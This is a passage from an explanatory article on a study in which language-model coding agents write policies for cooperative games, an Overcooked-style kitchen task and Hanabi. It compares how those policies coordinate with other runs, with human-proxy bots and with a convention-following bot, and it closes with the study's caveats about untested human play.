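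The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 and 77 when paired across runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 64 and 75. Ordinary self-play agents scored 90 and 80 with their own copies, but only 31 and 36 with agents from other runs. Because the kitchens were new, the coding agents were probably not just recalling solutions. They may still have agreed because they had learned from much the same human writing and so found the same choices natural. This is a legitimate way to coordinate, since people also rely on shared background knowledge, but it helps an agent work with a person only if that person finds the same choices natural.

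### Hanabi with human conventions

Hanabi is the clearest test of this because people have written down how they play it. Players build a pile of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. To give a hint, a player points out which of another player's cards have a certain colour or number.

Experienced Hanabi players get more from a hint than its literal meaning. Suppose the red, green and blue piles have reached 3, the yellow pile 4 and the purple pile 2. Bob's partner tells him that one of his cards is a 4. Under the H-group conventions, a widely shared set of rules, such a hint normally means "play this card", so Bob can infer that the card is red, green or blue, the only 4s that can be played now. But if it is the oldest card he has had no hint about, the one he would normally discard next, the hint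 may mean that he should keep it.

Chirra and colleagues tested agents with three partner bots. Two came from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) and are human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built from recorded games. The third, Will-Hanabi, comes from the Hanabi community and follows the H-group conventions. Some coding agents also received a written description of the basic H-group rules, called Level 1.

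| Agent | Other runs | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with very random actions in training | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning (fourth level) | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra with written conventions | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
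| Neural network guided by Astra's code | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows that agents that do well in cross-play, where they are paired with agents from other runs of the same method, may still fail with people. A strong reward for random actions during training raised the cross-play score from 15.6 to 24.4, almost the maximum, but did not improve the score with the human proxies. The runs had become compatible with one another but not with human conventions. Agents that cannot cooperate with other runs are still unlikely to do well with strangers.

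The written conventions helped greatly with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the same rules, but made little difference with the AH2AC2 bots, where Fable's score fell slightly but within the margin of error. People in the recorded games may have used more advanced conventions or followed the basic ones less strictly. Even without the description, Fable scored 14.9 with the Will-Hanabi bot, compared with 5.2 for off-belief learning. Prior knowledge probably helped, since the models could explain most of the H-group rules when asked, though they were worse at applying them to examples. Following a description also takes a capable model, as GPT-5.6 Luna's average between runs fell from 13.2 to 0.9 when it received the conventions.

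The code policies still played less well with one another than neural networks did. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long series of hints implies. They therefore trained a network by self-play with an extra penalty, 0.2 × −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the action the code policy would choose. The penalty pushes the network towards the code's human conventions, and the network learns to use them well through self-play. With GPT-6 Astra's code, this network scored 22.0 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the 21.1 that two copies of the bot score together.

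It also scored highest of the agents compared with the AH2AC2 bots, at 21.8, but the comparison left out the agent that Dizdarević and colleagues had trained with a clone of their full human dataset. That agent scored 22.59 in their own tests. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since off-belief learning scored 21.04 in one and 19.7 in the other. Still, a written description of conventions seems to have achieved nearly as much as a very large collection of recorded games.

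The policies also change how much they rely on a convention during play. For example, one policy that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote without the H-group description treats certain hints as a sign that a card is playable. If playing such a card loses a life, the policy gives these hints less weight, and after a second failure it uses only their literal meaning. Before giving a hint, it predicts which card its partner would discard next, and favours hints that protect important cards.

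No live person played with any of the coding agents. Chirra and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that their human proxies still need direct tests with human players. The proxies were used only in Hanabi. In the Test-Time kitchens, where partners have to invent a code together, the policies were tested only with other programs written by language models. A person might signal in a way that no such program would use, or might not realise that an onion on a counter is meant as a message.
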